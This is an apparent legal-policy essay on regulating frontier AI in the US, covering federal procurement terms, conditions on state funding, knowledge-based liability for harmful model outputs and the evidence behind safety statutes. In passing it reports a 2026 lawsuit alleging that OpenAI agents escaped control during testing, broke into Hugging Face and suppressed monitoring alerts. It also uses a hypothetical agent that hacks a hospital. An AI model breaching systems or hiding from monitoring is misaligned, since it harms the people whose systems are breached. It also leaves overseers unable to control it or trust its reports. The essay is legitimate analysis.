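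After objections, GSA softened the clause in a June redraft that pulled back from the sweeping licence, capped what a supplier would pay for removing a model, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the unbiased AI principles (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Around 1 October, GSA issued a final version as a "deviation", which let it use the clause before completing a formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The final version included some changes that industry groups wanted and was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026).

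The case for such terms has some merit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. On this view, a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but it can't keep a say over operations while it remains a critical supplier.

The First Amendment gives a developer little help against an "all lawful uses" term, because the term concerns what the buyer does with the product and the developer can still publish its objections. A legislature that wants to preserve developers' safety limits would need a statute, since the next administration can otherwise easily reverse a safety condition. The statute could, for example, forbid agencies from making a supplier remove a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons or loss of control of the model unless a named official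 approves the change in writing.

### When the recipient is a state

The federal government also uses money to influence state AI laws. The limits on this practice come from Congress's spending power and the states' independence, because the First Amendment doesn't give a state free-speech rights against Congress.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court said that a funding condition must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, relate to the purpose of the money, and not induce a state to violate the Constitution. The pressure also must not amount to compulsion, and South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states that refused to expand the Medicaid health programme could lose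 all their existing Medicaid money, more than 10% of an average state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head", and seven justices found it coercive.

Efforts to discourage state AI laws have centred on a $42.45 billion federal programme for building broadband networks. In 2025 senators proposed tying this money to a pause on state AI regulation, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the pause. That December President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of the programme's leftover money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows. A law can qualify as onerous under the order if it may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. A state could therefore lose money over a disclosure law that no court has found unconstitutional.

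A state's best argument against this condition is probably that Congress never set it. The 2021 statute that created the programme doesn't mention AI laws, and a president can't add terms that Congress didn't authorise. The Ninth Circuit applied that rule in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), when it ruled against an order to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. The condition is also only weakly related to the purpose of the money. The order's rationale is that a patchwork of AI laws would hold back applications that need fast networks, whereas the drinking age in *Dole* directly affected deaths on the roads that Congress was paying for. Coercion is probably a weaker argument, because California's entire allocation from the programme was about $1.86 billion, less than 1% of one year's state budget, which is much nearer to *Dole* than to *NFIB*.

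Congress could solve the authority problem by writing the condition into a statute. It could also use its spending power to pay states to adopt safety standards. Under *Dole*, though, federal funding wouldn't make a state law valid if it violated the First Amendment.

### How much pressure government money creates

Direct government sales are a small share of revenue for the largest developers. If the defence department had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year, at most 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate it reported in February 2026. A state contract would usually be worth even less. This helps the government in court because suppliers have a real choice about whether to accept its terms, but it also makes those terms easy to refuse.

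The government's larger leverage comes through companies that do business with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that pressure came from controlling other companies' purchases, which Lin classed as regulation. A government that kept to ordinary purchasing terms would have a stronger constitutional position but far less influence.

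Resellers weaken that influence further. Agencies often buy a model inside another company's product, and Vought's guidance acknowledges that what they can learn in those cases depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with the whole clause, although it had accepted the provider's standard online terms and couldn't negotiate them. An agency that wants a tested, secured model would do better to contract with the developer directly, or to approve a list of tested models that resellers may use. Neither step would affect a developer that sells nothing to the government.

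Public computing gives the state more leverage over smaller recipients. A university group that can't afford its own cluster may have no other way to train a large model, so it will probably accept security terms that a frontier developer would refuse. But these groups are much less likely to train the most dangerous models.

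## Liability that requires knowledge or recklessness

Liability for harm can apply even to developers that sell nothing to the government. A legislature can hold a developer liable when its model helps someone kill people, and let the developer decide how to prevent that. If the model helped by writing something, the developer will argue that the state is punishing speech. A drafter can weaken that argument by requiring scienter, a state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness. A developer that was unaware of a danger would then not be liable, so it has less reason to make its model refuse lawful questions.

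### Why state of mind protects speech

The idea goes back to *Smith v. California*, the 1959 case that Barthold cites to show that booksellers will carry fewer lawful books if they are liable for every book they sell. Eleazer Smith was sentenced to 30 days in jail for selling a pulp novel he had never read, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Smith v. California*. The Los Angeles ordinance required no proof that he knew what the book contained. A chatbot's developer is in a worse position, because Smith could have read his stock but nobody can inspect answers the model hasn't written yet.

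The Court didn't decide which state of mind would be enough. Its opinion, reprinted on FindLaw, also left open whether a state could sometimes make a bookseller "investigate further" or explain why he hadn't. That helps people drafting AI laws, because it suggests that a state may be able to combine a scienter requirement with a duty to test.

Defamation law supplied more precise standards. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over a civil-rights advertisement with minor errors. The Court held that public officials can't recover damages for false statements about their official conduct unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a communist. The Court held that states could let private people recover damages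 for lesser fault, such as negligence, but not without any fault. Punitive damages still required proof of knowledge or recklessness.

A drafter could copy that arrangement by letting victims recover their losses for negligence and reserving punitive damages for recklessness. But defamation law punishes false statements, which have little value in themselves. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous because they are accurate, and courts usually give accurate statements more protection.

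*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) extended this reasoning to threats. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician, including one that told her to die, and Colorado convicted him of stalking without proving that he understood how threatening they were. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that the state must show at least recklessness. She worried that people would otherwise hold back lawful words for fear that they or a court would misjudge them, or for fear of legal costs (Harvard Law Review, "*Counterman v. Colorado*," 2023). Justices Barrett and Thomas dissented and would have asked only how a reasonable listener would take the words.

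Recklessness isn't necessarily the minimum mental state for AI liability. *Counterman* was a criminal case about threats, and Kagan noted that incitement requires more than recklessness because it is so close to political advocacy. A recipe for poison gas isn't close to advocacy, so recklessness seems a reasonable guess for what a court would require if it treated AI outputs as speech. The Harvard comment also argues that the Court should have treated the case as one about stalking, a pattern of conduct that poses little risk to lawful speech. By that logic, a law about what an AI agent does can have a weaker scienter requirement than a law about what a chatbot tells people.

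### Dangerous instructions

The strictest precedent is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Weapons instructions would rarely meet this test, since a would-be attacker may need months to use them. But lower courts have refused to apply *Brandenburg* to people who knowingly taught others how to commit a specific crime, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts. These cases included tax-fraud seminars, help with making illegal drugs, and bomb lessons for an expected riot.

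Publishers have usually won when they meant no harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, and held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. If a victim sued a chatbot developer, the two sides would dispute whether the model is more like the encyclopedia or the charts.

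In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let a suit against a publisher proceed because of the publisher's state of mind. A hired killer had followed Paladin's manual *Hit Man* when he murdered three people in Maryland, and their relatives sued. To get an early ruling, Paladin stipulated that it had intended to help criminals and had known they would use the book to plan murders. An AI developer is unlikely to make that concession, so *Rice* is more useful for showing that the First Amendment permits such liability than for proving a case.

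Congress passed its own rule in 1999, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), which is the federal ban on weapons instructions mentioned earlier. Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed a ban after someone posted a bomb recipe online within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, describing a bomb similar to the one used there. House and Senate negotiators removed the ban from three bills before Congress enacted a version that followed Justice Department advice. The law covers explosives as well as weapons of mass destruction, and it requires either intent that someone use the information for a violent federal crime or knowledge that a particular recipient plans to. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face fines of up to $500,000. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842* summarises the 2026 text of the code, which still includes the ban.

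The words about a particular recipient matter a great deal for AI. Feinstein's original text covered a person who knew that the information "will be used" for a crime. A developer with a billion users could be almost certain that one of them will misuse its model without knowing which one, and that isn't enough under the enacted text.

The Fifth Circuit's 1972 decision upholding an older law on riots, 18 U.S.C. § 231, is weak support for punishing carelessness. The law appears to set a lower standard, because it covers anyone who teaches the use of explosives "having reason to know" that someone will use them in a civil disorder. But the court described the law as requiring intent or knowledge.

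In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies hadn't consciously taken part in the attack, even though they knew in general that the group used their services.

A developer would say that it is just as indifferent to its users. The analogy is imperfect because a model that works out an attacker's plan does more than carry his messages. *Taamneh* also interpreted a statute and didn't set a constitutional limit. The Court noted that the plaintiffs had identified no legal duty to remove the group's accounts, but a legislature can create one.

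### One attack under five standards

Suppose that in March a developer's testers ask a new model 200 times for help releasing a toxic chemical in a crowded station, and it gives usable help 12 times. A safety manager recommends delaying the release. The company instead adds a filter, which cuts the figure to 4 in 200, and releases the model in April. In June a man uses the model to plan an attack that injures 60 people.

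| Standard | What the victims must prove about the developer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing about its care or state of mind | Liable |
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable developer would have | Probably liable, if a better filter or a short delay was practical |
| Recklessness | It was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | Uncertain |
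| Knowledge | It was aware that the harm was practically certain | Not liable |
| Intent | It consciously wanted the harm | Not liable |

The recklessness claim is close because the March tests show that the company was aware of the danger, but it also tried to reduce that danger with the filter. A jury would have to decide whether the remaining risk was justifiable. The victims would have a strong case if the company had released the model without the filter. If it had never run the tests, they might still prove negligence but would have little evidence of recklessness.

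The company's knowledge could become relevant if its monitoring system had flagged the man's conversations. If an employee had read them, realised what he was planning and let the model keep helping him, the company would be close to violating § 842(p).

The choice of standard also affects users who aren't planning an attack. Under strict liability, the company has good reason to refuse a chemistry student's question about chlorine, because it is liable if the answer contributes to harm and gains almost nothing from answering. A negligence standard weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because the company can't be sure what a jury will consider reasonable. Under a recklessness standard, the company can answer with more confidence.

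### What must the developer know?

A statute that requires only that a developer act "knowingly" does not specify what the developer must have known. A legislature could require knowledge that the particular answer was dangerous. This version would be the easiest to defend under the First Amendment, but it would almost never apply. Employees don't read most answers before users do, so it would mainly cover companies that ignored an alert about one user.

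The law could instead require that the developer knew its model could give dangerous answers. This version is too broad because every frontier developer knows that users sometimes get around safety training, so all of them would always meet the requirement. The law would then work much like strict liability and discourage lawful answers, the kind of effect that worried the Court in *Smith*.

The best option is probably knowledge that a specific safeguard was failing. Developers can learn this from tests, from outside researchers and from their own monitoring, and they can do something about it. A clause might read:

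> A large frontier developer is liable for deaths and injuries from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack if (1) its model gave the attacker material help that was not otherwise publicly available, and (2) before the model gave that help, the developer knew of a specific failure in its safeguards against such help, or consciously disregarded a substantial risk of one, and did not take reasonable steps to correct it.

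In the station example, the victims would point to the 4 attempts in 200 that still succeeded after the company added its filter. The company would argue that the filter was a reasonable step. The dispute would be about how the company handled a known defect, not whether its model should discuss chemistry. A court might still apply First Amendment scrutiny because the harm came through words, but the state could show that a developer can avoid liability without refusing lawful questions.

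### What a fault requirement misses

The most serious objection is that a high standard rewards ignorance. The company in the example risks liability because it tested its model and recorded the results. A rival that ran no tests, or told its staff to report problems only by telephone, would be harder to sue.

A scienter requirement also works poorly when an AI system causes harm that nobody directed. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network while pursuing a harmless assignment, no user planned the attack and no employee knew about it. The system may have planned every step, but current law doesn't treat an AI system as a defendant with a state of mind, so under a knowledge standard the hospital may have nobody to sue.

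It can be hard to prove that a company knew about a danger when the knowledge was split among its employees. One engineer may know that the filter fails in Portuguese, while another knows that the model can plan a chemical attack, and neither tells the executive who approves the release. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have refused to do this in fraud cases and require that at least one person had the guilty state of mind.

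### How to draft around those problems

**Wilful blindness.** A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), where it treated a company as knowing about a patent because it had copied a rival's deep fryer and hidden that from the lawyer it hired to look for patents. An AI statute should say that cancelling or refusing a relevant test can count as a deliberate step, since a court might otherwise see it as inaction. The clause still wouldn't cover a developer that never suspected a problem.

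For that developer, the legislature needs a separate duty to test, written like the clauses on weapons and hacking discussed earlier. The state could then fine a company for failing to test, without having to prove what the company knew. To address scattered knowledge, the statute could also require testers to report in writing and treat the developer as knowing whatever they report.

**Presumptions.** After an attack, the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A statute could presume recklessness unless the developer proves otherwise, but that is risky where speech is involved. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California had required veterans seeking a tax exemption to show that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government. The Supreme Court struck down the procedure because people who bear the burden of proof will avoid lawful speech that could be mistaken for unlawful speech. A safer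 rule would require the developer to produce its test results and monitoring logs, and would let the jury draw conclusions against a developer that hadn't kept any. The victims would still have to prove recklessness.

A safe harbour protects a company that takes specified precautions. Minnesota's nudification law lacks one. An AI statute could protect a developer that runs the required tests, fixes serious failures within 30 days and monitors for new ones. This would also answer much of the objection that liability based on knowledge discourages testing, because a developer that looks for problems and fixes them would have more legal protection than one that doesn't look. The protection should end if the developer learns of a failure and misses the deadline for fixing it. Otherwise a company could pass its tests in January, ignore a widely shared jailbreak in June and still be protected.

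A law doesn't need to require knowledge or recklessness for security failures that have nothing to do with expression. If thieves steal a model's weights because a server had no password, or an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers because staff left a test system connected to the internet, the state can apply ordinary negligence. *Arcara*, the bookshop closure case, should keep most First Amendment arguments out of such a suit. A legislature could also choose strict liability for break-ins by autonomous systems, as courts already do for blasting. That might be bad policy if it made useful agents too expensive, but it would raise a much smaller speech problem than strict liability for a model's answers.

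A lawyer whose client was harmed by a chatbot's advice would try to avoid the recklessness requirement by calling the model's training a "security failure" and suing for negligence. A drafter should therefore limit the negligence section to theft, unauthorised access and actions the system takes itself, and exclude harm that occurs because a person read and followed an answer.

### Fault standards in current laws and bills

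California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act penalise developers for breaking the statutes' own rules, not for an attack, and mostly do so regardless of state of mind. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework can owe a penalty even if nobody at the company realised it. The exceptions include SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which has a good-faith exemption, and New York's deadline for reporting incidents, which can start to run before a developer is certain that one has occurred.

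The strict rule about frameworks makes a developer liable for every departure from its promises, which gives it reason to promise less. This resembles the self-censorship in *Smith*. A legislature could excuse minor departures that the developer discovers, corrects and discloses.

Since January 2026, another California statute, AB 316, has barred developers and users of AI systems from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This helps the hospital in our example, but the hospital must still prove whatever fault its claim requires.

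Two federal bills introduced in 2025 take opposite approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. People could sue over careless design or inadequate warnings, and they could sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect without proving carelessness. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published specified information about their models. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The LEAD Act would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, at least where the supposed defect is something a chatbot said.

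### The November 2026 lawsuits

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court over its system's break-in at Hugging Face that July and other incidents. He relied on two existing laws, against unfair competition and public nuisances (conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health, safety or property). California's unfair competition law generally doesn't require proof of knowledge, but Bonta still accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also uses the language of negligence, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

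Bonta has good reason to allege both. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. Evidence of knowledge would also support a severe remedy. Bonta says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

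Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe only $200,000, although counting every misled customer could make the total far larger. His request that OpenAI change its practices and give up profits is therefore likely to matter more. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

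The hacking claims should raise few First Amendment problems, because they concern how OpenAI contained its agents. The deception claims are about speech, but a state can punish misleading commercial statements. Specific promises about safeguards are easier to prove false than general statements about valuing safety.

The complaint also gives some support to the objection about testing. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. Silence would also be risky, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigators. But a safe harbour for prompt disclosure would give companies a clearer reason to be open.

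Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the same two laws. They want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including building artificial general intelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. That may give them standing, because California's supreme court accepted a similar injury in 2023.

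The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders to show that the companies understand the danger. One example is Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. The First Amendment lets a plaintiff use a defendant's words as evidence of what it knew. But Amodei's estimate is about AI's future as a whole and doesn't show that Anthropic knew of a failing safeguard in any particular model. It is closer to the general awareness that wasn't enough in *Taamneh*. If courts gave such statements much weight, executives would also have a reason to stop warning the public.

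The remedy is an even bigger problem for the nonprofits. An order against all new frontier models would stop harmless ones along with dangerous ones, and a developer would call it a prior restraint. Florida's own case against OpenAI accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. In September the state made a narrower request, asking the judge to bar new models developed without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In the nonprofits' case, a judge could issue a still narrower order, requiring a company to stop running a particular model until it fixed a failure that the plaintiffs had proved.

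## Legislative findings and the evidence behind a law

A state usually has to defend an AI safety law before any catastrophe, without the evidence that someone suing a developer after an attack would have. It may have only weeks to persuade a judge that the danger is real and that the law would reduce it. The amount of proof the judge demands depends on the legal test, so a legislature should check which duties its evidence can support before choosing a design.

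Legislatures usually explain a law in findings, statements at the start of the statute about the facts and aims behind it. Findings help because they record the state's purpose and show that lawmakers considered the problem, but a judge can reject them. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), Virginia had fined a newspaper company for naming a judge whom a confidential commission was investigating. The state's highest court relied on the legislature's view that such reports endangered the justice system. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that deference to a finding "cannot limit judicial inquiry when First Amendment rights are at stake". It noted that more than 40 states had similar commissions and hadn't needed criminal penalties.

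### The proof each test demands

A state needs no evidence to defend a law under rational-basis review. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court thought it "very doubtful" that New York's finding about the harm sexual magazines do to minors was accepted science, but upheld the law anyway. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court remarked that it couldn't have dismissed that doubt so easily under strict scrutiny. *Zauderer* review requires slightly more than rational-basis review, because the state must point to a harm that is at least potentially real.

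Intermediate scrutiny requires actual evidence. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), Florida had barred accountants from approaching potential business clients in person, supposedly to prevent fraud. The state lost because its main evidence was a statement from a former chairman of the state accountancy board, and it had no studies and no example of a Florida accountant who had misled anyone this way. Two years later, in *Florida Bar v. Went For It*, the Court upheld a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. The Bar had submitted a 106-page summary of a two-year study. The Court accepted it even though the dissenters complained that it barely explained its methods, so the research doesn't have to be excellent.

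Strict scrutiny requires much stronger evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court required a "direct causal link" and said that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". California's psychological studies showed only correlations with small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. Other media had much the same effects, including cartoons, which California had not restricted. The Court also thought the industry's voluntary ratings already did much of what the state wanted.

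Many AI safety studies would face similar objections. A model's high score on a biology exam doesn't show that it helps people make a pathogen, or that it helps more than a textbook would. A trial that compares people using the model with people using only the internet can show whether the model helps more than existing sources. If the participants do real laboratory work, the trial also gives some evidence of whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

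### How the government won *Turner* on its second attempt

The *Turner* litigation, over the federal rule requiring cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, shows how evidence can save a law under intermediate scrutiny. Congress had held hearings for three years and found that many stations would weaken or fail without the rule. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), four justices said the government still had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce them. The Court sent the case back for more evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the findings were enough by themselves, because most households had cable and a station that lost those viewers would clearly suffer.

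The two sides spent another 18 months on the facts and produced tens of thousands of pages. According to the Court's 1997 opinion, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year by the time Congress acted. The operators also had good evidence, since only 31 stations had closed while no such rule was in force, and 263 had opened. The Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. It asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, and said that Congress need not "wait until the entire harm occurs". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that judges owe some deference to Congress's predictions but also have an "independent duty" to examine the law.

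The government also proved that the burden was small, since 94.5% of cable systems hadn't dropped any programme to comply. It had this evidence because the rule was in force during the case. A state can't collect that kind of evidence if a judge has already blocked its law, so it needs more of its record ready at the start.

### Forecasts about national security

Courts have been most willing to accept predictions about national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court relied on a State Department official's statement and on Congress's finding that any contribution to a foreign terrorist group helps it commit crimes. The government didn't have to show that lessons in international law had ever contributed to an attack.

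The 2025 TikTok case went further in one respect, because the feared harm hadn't occurred. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because it had better ways to get such information. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from China's long record of collecting data on Americans and from Chinese laws that compel companies to cooperate. The ABA Journal attributes the Court's deference to the security context. The context explains part of the deference, but the Court took its language about "predictive judgments" from *Turner*, a cable television case.

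Drafters shouldn't rely too heavily on *Humanitarian Law Project*. In *Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court called it an "unusual application" of strict scrutiny and the only First Amendment case in which the Court had held that a law triggered that test and passed. That description makes Mark and Scher's argument that AI licensing could survive strict scrutiny look weaker.

### Do states get the same deference?

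*Paxton* is the best precedent for states. Texas required pornographic websites to verify users' ages, and the Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny. The Court didn't ask Texas for a study showing that the law would work, reasoning that shops had long checked customers' ages and that gambling and alcohol websites already used the same methods. It also refused to strike the law down just because content filters might burden adults less. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, would have made Texas show that no less restrictive method would achieve its goal.

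The Court didn't apply *Turner* deference to California's law in *Brown* because the law was content-based and so faced a stricter test, not because a state had passed it. A state whose law faces intermediate scrutiny can therefore probably expect deference close to what Congress received in *Turner*, at least if it has held hearings and studied the problem. It can't rely on tradition as Texas did, because there is no long history of testing AI models for weapons knowledge.

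The extra deference courts give on national security is less likely to help a state. Courts defer because Congress and the president conduct foreign policy and have intelligence agencies, and state legislatures don't. If the Justice Department joined a developer's suit and told the judge that California had exaggerated the danger, the same deference could count against California.

States can rely on each other's evidence. In *Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let a small city use Seattle's experience to justify restricting where adult cinemas could open. New York and Illinois should similarly be able to use California's research, provided it is relevant to the duties their own laws impose.

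### Proving a catastrophe that hasn't happened

The argument that prediction suffices rests on the size of the harm. If the first successful attack could kill a million people, a law that has to wait for a demonstrated attack will come too late. The Supreme Court let Congress act early in both *Turner* and the TikTok case. Four justices had adopted a similar idea in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Under their test, a formula from Judge Learned Hand, courts ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies the restriction. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths then counts the same as 100 certain deaths.

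But *Dennis* upheld prison sentences for Communist Party leaders, who had taught revolution without starting one. If the imagined disaster is big enough, the formula can justify suppressing almost anything. Justice Louis Brandeis had warned in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that "Men feared witches and burnt women." *Brandenburg* replaced the *Dennis* approach for advocacy, requiring that lawless action be imminent and likely. Critics of prediction can also distinguish the government's later victories, because in each case Congress was extending a pattern rather than predicting a wholly new event. Cable companies had already dropped stations, the terrorist groups had already killed people, and China had already collected data.

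The critics are right about what courts have done, but a state can meet much of their standard by dividing the catastrophe into steps. It could show separately that a model gives useful help with a weapon, that users can get past its safeguards, and that some people want to use such weapons. The third step needs no forecast, because the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Each step would rest on observed evidence, even though nobody has observed the whole sequence. The state would still have to predict that the steps will combine, and that prediction resembles the inference the Court accepted about China.

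The degree of certainty it is reasonable to require should also depend on what the law restricts. Brandeis was writing about a woman convicted for belonging to a political party. A duty to isolate a model that can break into computers doesn't stop anyone from speaking, so a judge has much less reason to fear a mistaken forecast.

### What SB 53's findings leave out

SB 53 begins with 16 findings, which AGORA reprints. They are weaker than the evidence California had. The main finding on danger is only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. Another refers to legislative testimony and the California expert report. None includes a test result or describes an incident.

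Newsom commissioned that report, and Cease and colleagues describe it as the basis of SB 53. The report argues that good policy can rest on modelling, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as on harms that have already occurred. It also draws on industries such as tobacco, where companies knew about dangers that the public didn't. That comparison helps explain why a state would want disclosure, but it doesn't prove that any particular AI model is dangerous.

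California could have written more specific findings in September 2025. That April the nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on hard questions about laboratory virology, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent.

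SB 53's best finding is that leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers" provide consistent and sufficient information. This is the right answer to the objection about voluntary ratings that defeated California in *Brown*, but it names no company and gives no example. A judge applying strict scrutiny would want to know which developers omitted information and what they omitted.

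Developers could also quote the findings against the law. In one, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. This matters little under intermediate scrutiny, because a state can address one part of a problem at a time. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could argue that the law ignores dangerous models, much as California's video game law ignored cartoons. In another finding, the legislature describes its intent as "to create more transparency", which could lead a judge to ask what the transparency is for.

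### Which evidence supports which duty

A state writing findings now could add evidence from 2026, including OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face break-in. But evidence that strongly supports one legal duty may not support another.

| Evidence | Duty it supports best | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet | Testing for weapons assistance and publishing the results | That a better plan leads to a working weapon |
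| A developer's own classification of its model as high-risk | Safeguards for that model | How likely harm is, if the developer was being cautious |
| Break-ins and escapes during testing | Containment, capability tests and incident reports | Anything about weapons advice |
| Voluntary frameworks that omit facts or that companies later weaken | Publishing a framework and following it | That publication prevents attacks |
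| The California expert report | Disclosure and whistleblower protection in general | That a particular duty works |

The state's evidence is strongest for the duties that face the least demanding scrutiny. Containment duties face at most intermediate scrutiny, and the state can support them by citing actual break-ins. A duty to publish forecasts of catastrophic risk may face strict scrutiny, but there is little evidence that publishing a forecast makes a catastrophe less likely. California had the same problem when it required companies to disclose emissions from their suppliers and customers. WilmerHale reports that the Ninth Circuit considered the link between those emissions and investors' decisions "too attenuated".

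Some of the state's best evidence may also be secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from California's public records law. In the TikTok case, the U.S. Supreme Court relied only on the public record, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had "no business" considering evidence the government had hidden from TikTok. California could show a developer its own reports, but it would need permission or a protective order to use another developer's. For this reason, the yearly summaries that SB 53 requires from 2027 could be useful in court if they contain enough detail.

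### How a record can hurt

A legislative record can also be evidence of a bad motive. *Sorrell* concerned a Vermont law on drug companies' use of prescription records. The legislature had written in its findings that drug marketing often conflicted with the state's goals and that the marketplace for ideas about medicines was one-sided. The Supreme Court used those findings to conclude that Vermont was targeting a viewpoint.

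xAI's similar argument against AB 2013 failed, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, partly because the remarks about bias that it found in a Senate floor analysis (a staff document that explains a bill to members before they vote) came from a supporter and not a legislator. Even so, challengers will look for such statements. SB 53's own floor analysis, in GovBuddy's collection, lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sources, so a challenger will probably read what those groups said about it.

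A law can survive careless remarks by the legislators who passed it. In *O'Brien*, the Court upheld a law that was neutral on its face, even though congressional committee reports showed concern about defiant protesters who burned their draft cards. In the TikTok case, the House report dealt overwhelmingly with data collection, which helped persuade the Court that Congress would have passed the law even if it hadn't been concerned about propaganda. Lawmakers who worry about both bioweapons and chatbots' politics should address them in separate bills with separate hearings. Deleting awkward passages from a report won't help much if the bill's text still reflects them.

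### Building the record

A drafter should first state the government's interest as a physical harm the law is meant to prevent. "Preventing mass-casualty attacks and unauthorised break-ins by AI systems" is much easier to defend than "promoting responsible AI". In *Turner*, both sides tried to redefine Congress's purpose once they saw the evidence, and the Court held them to the purpose in the statute.

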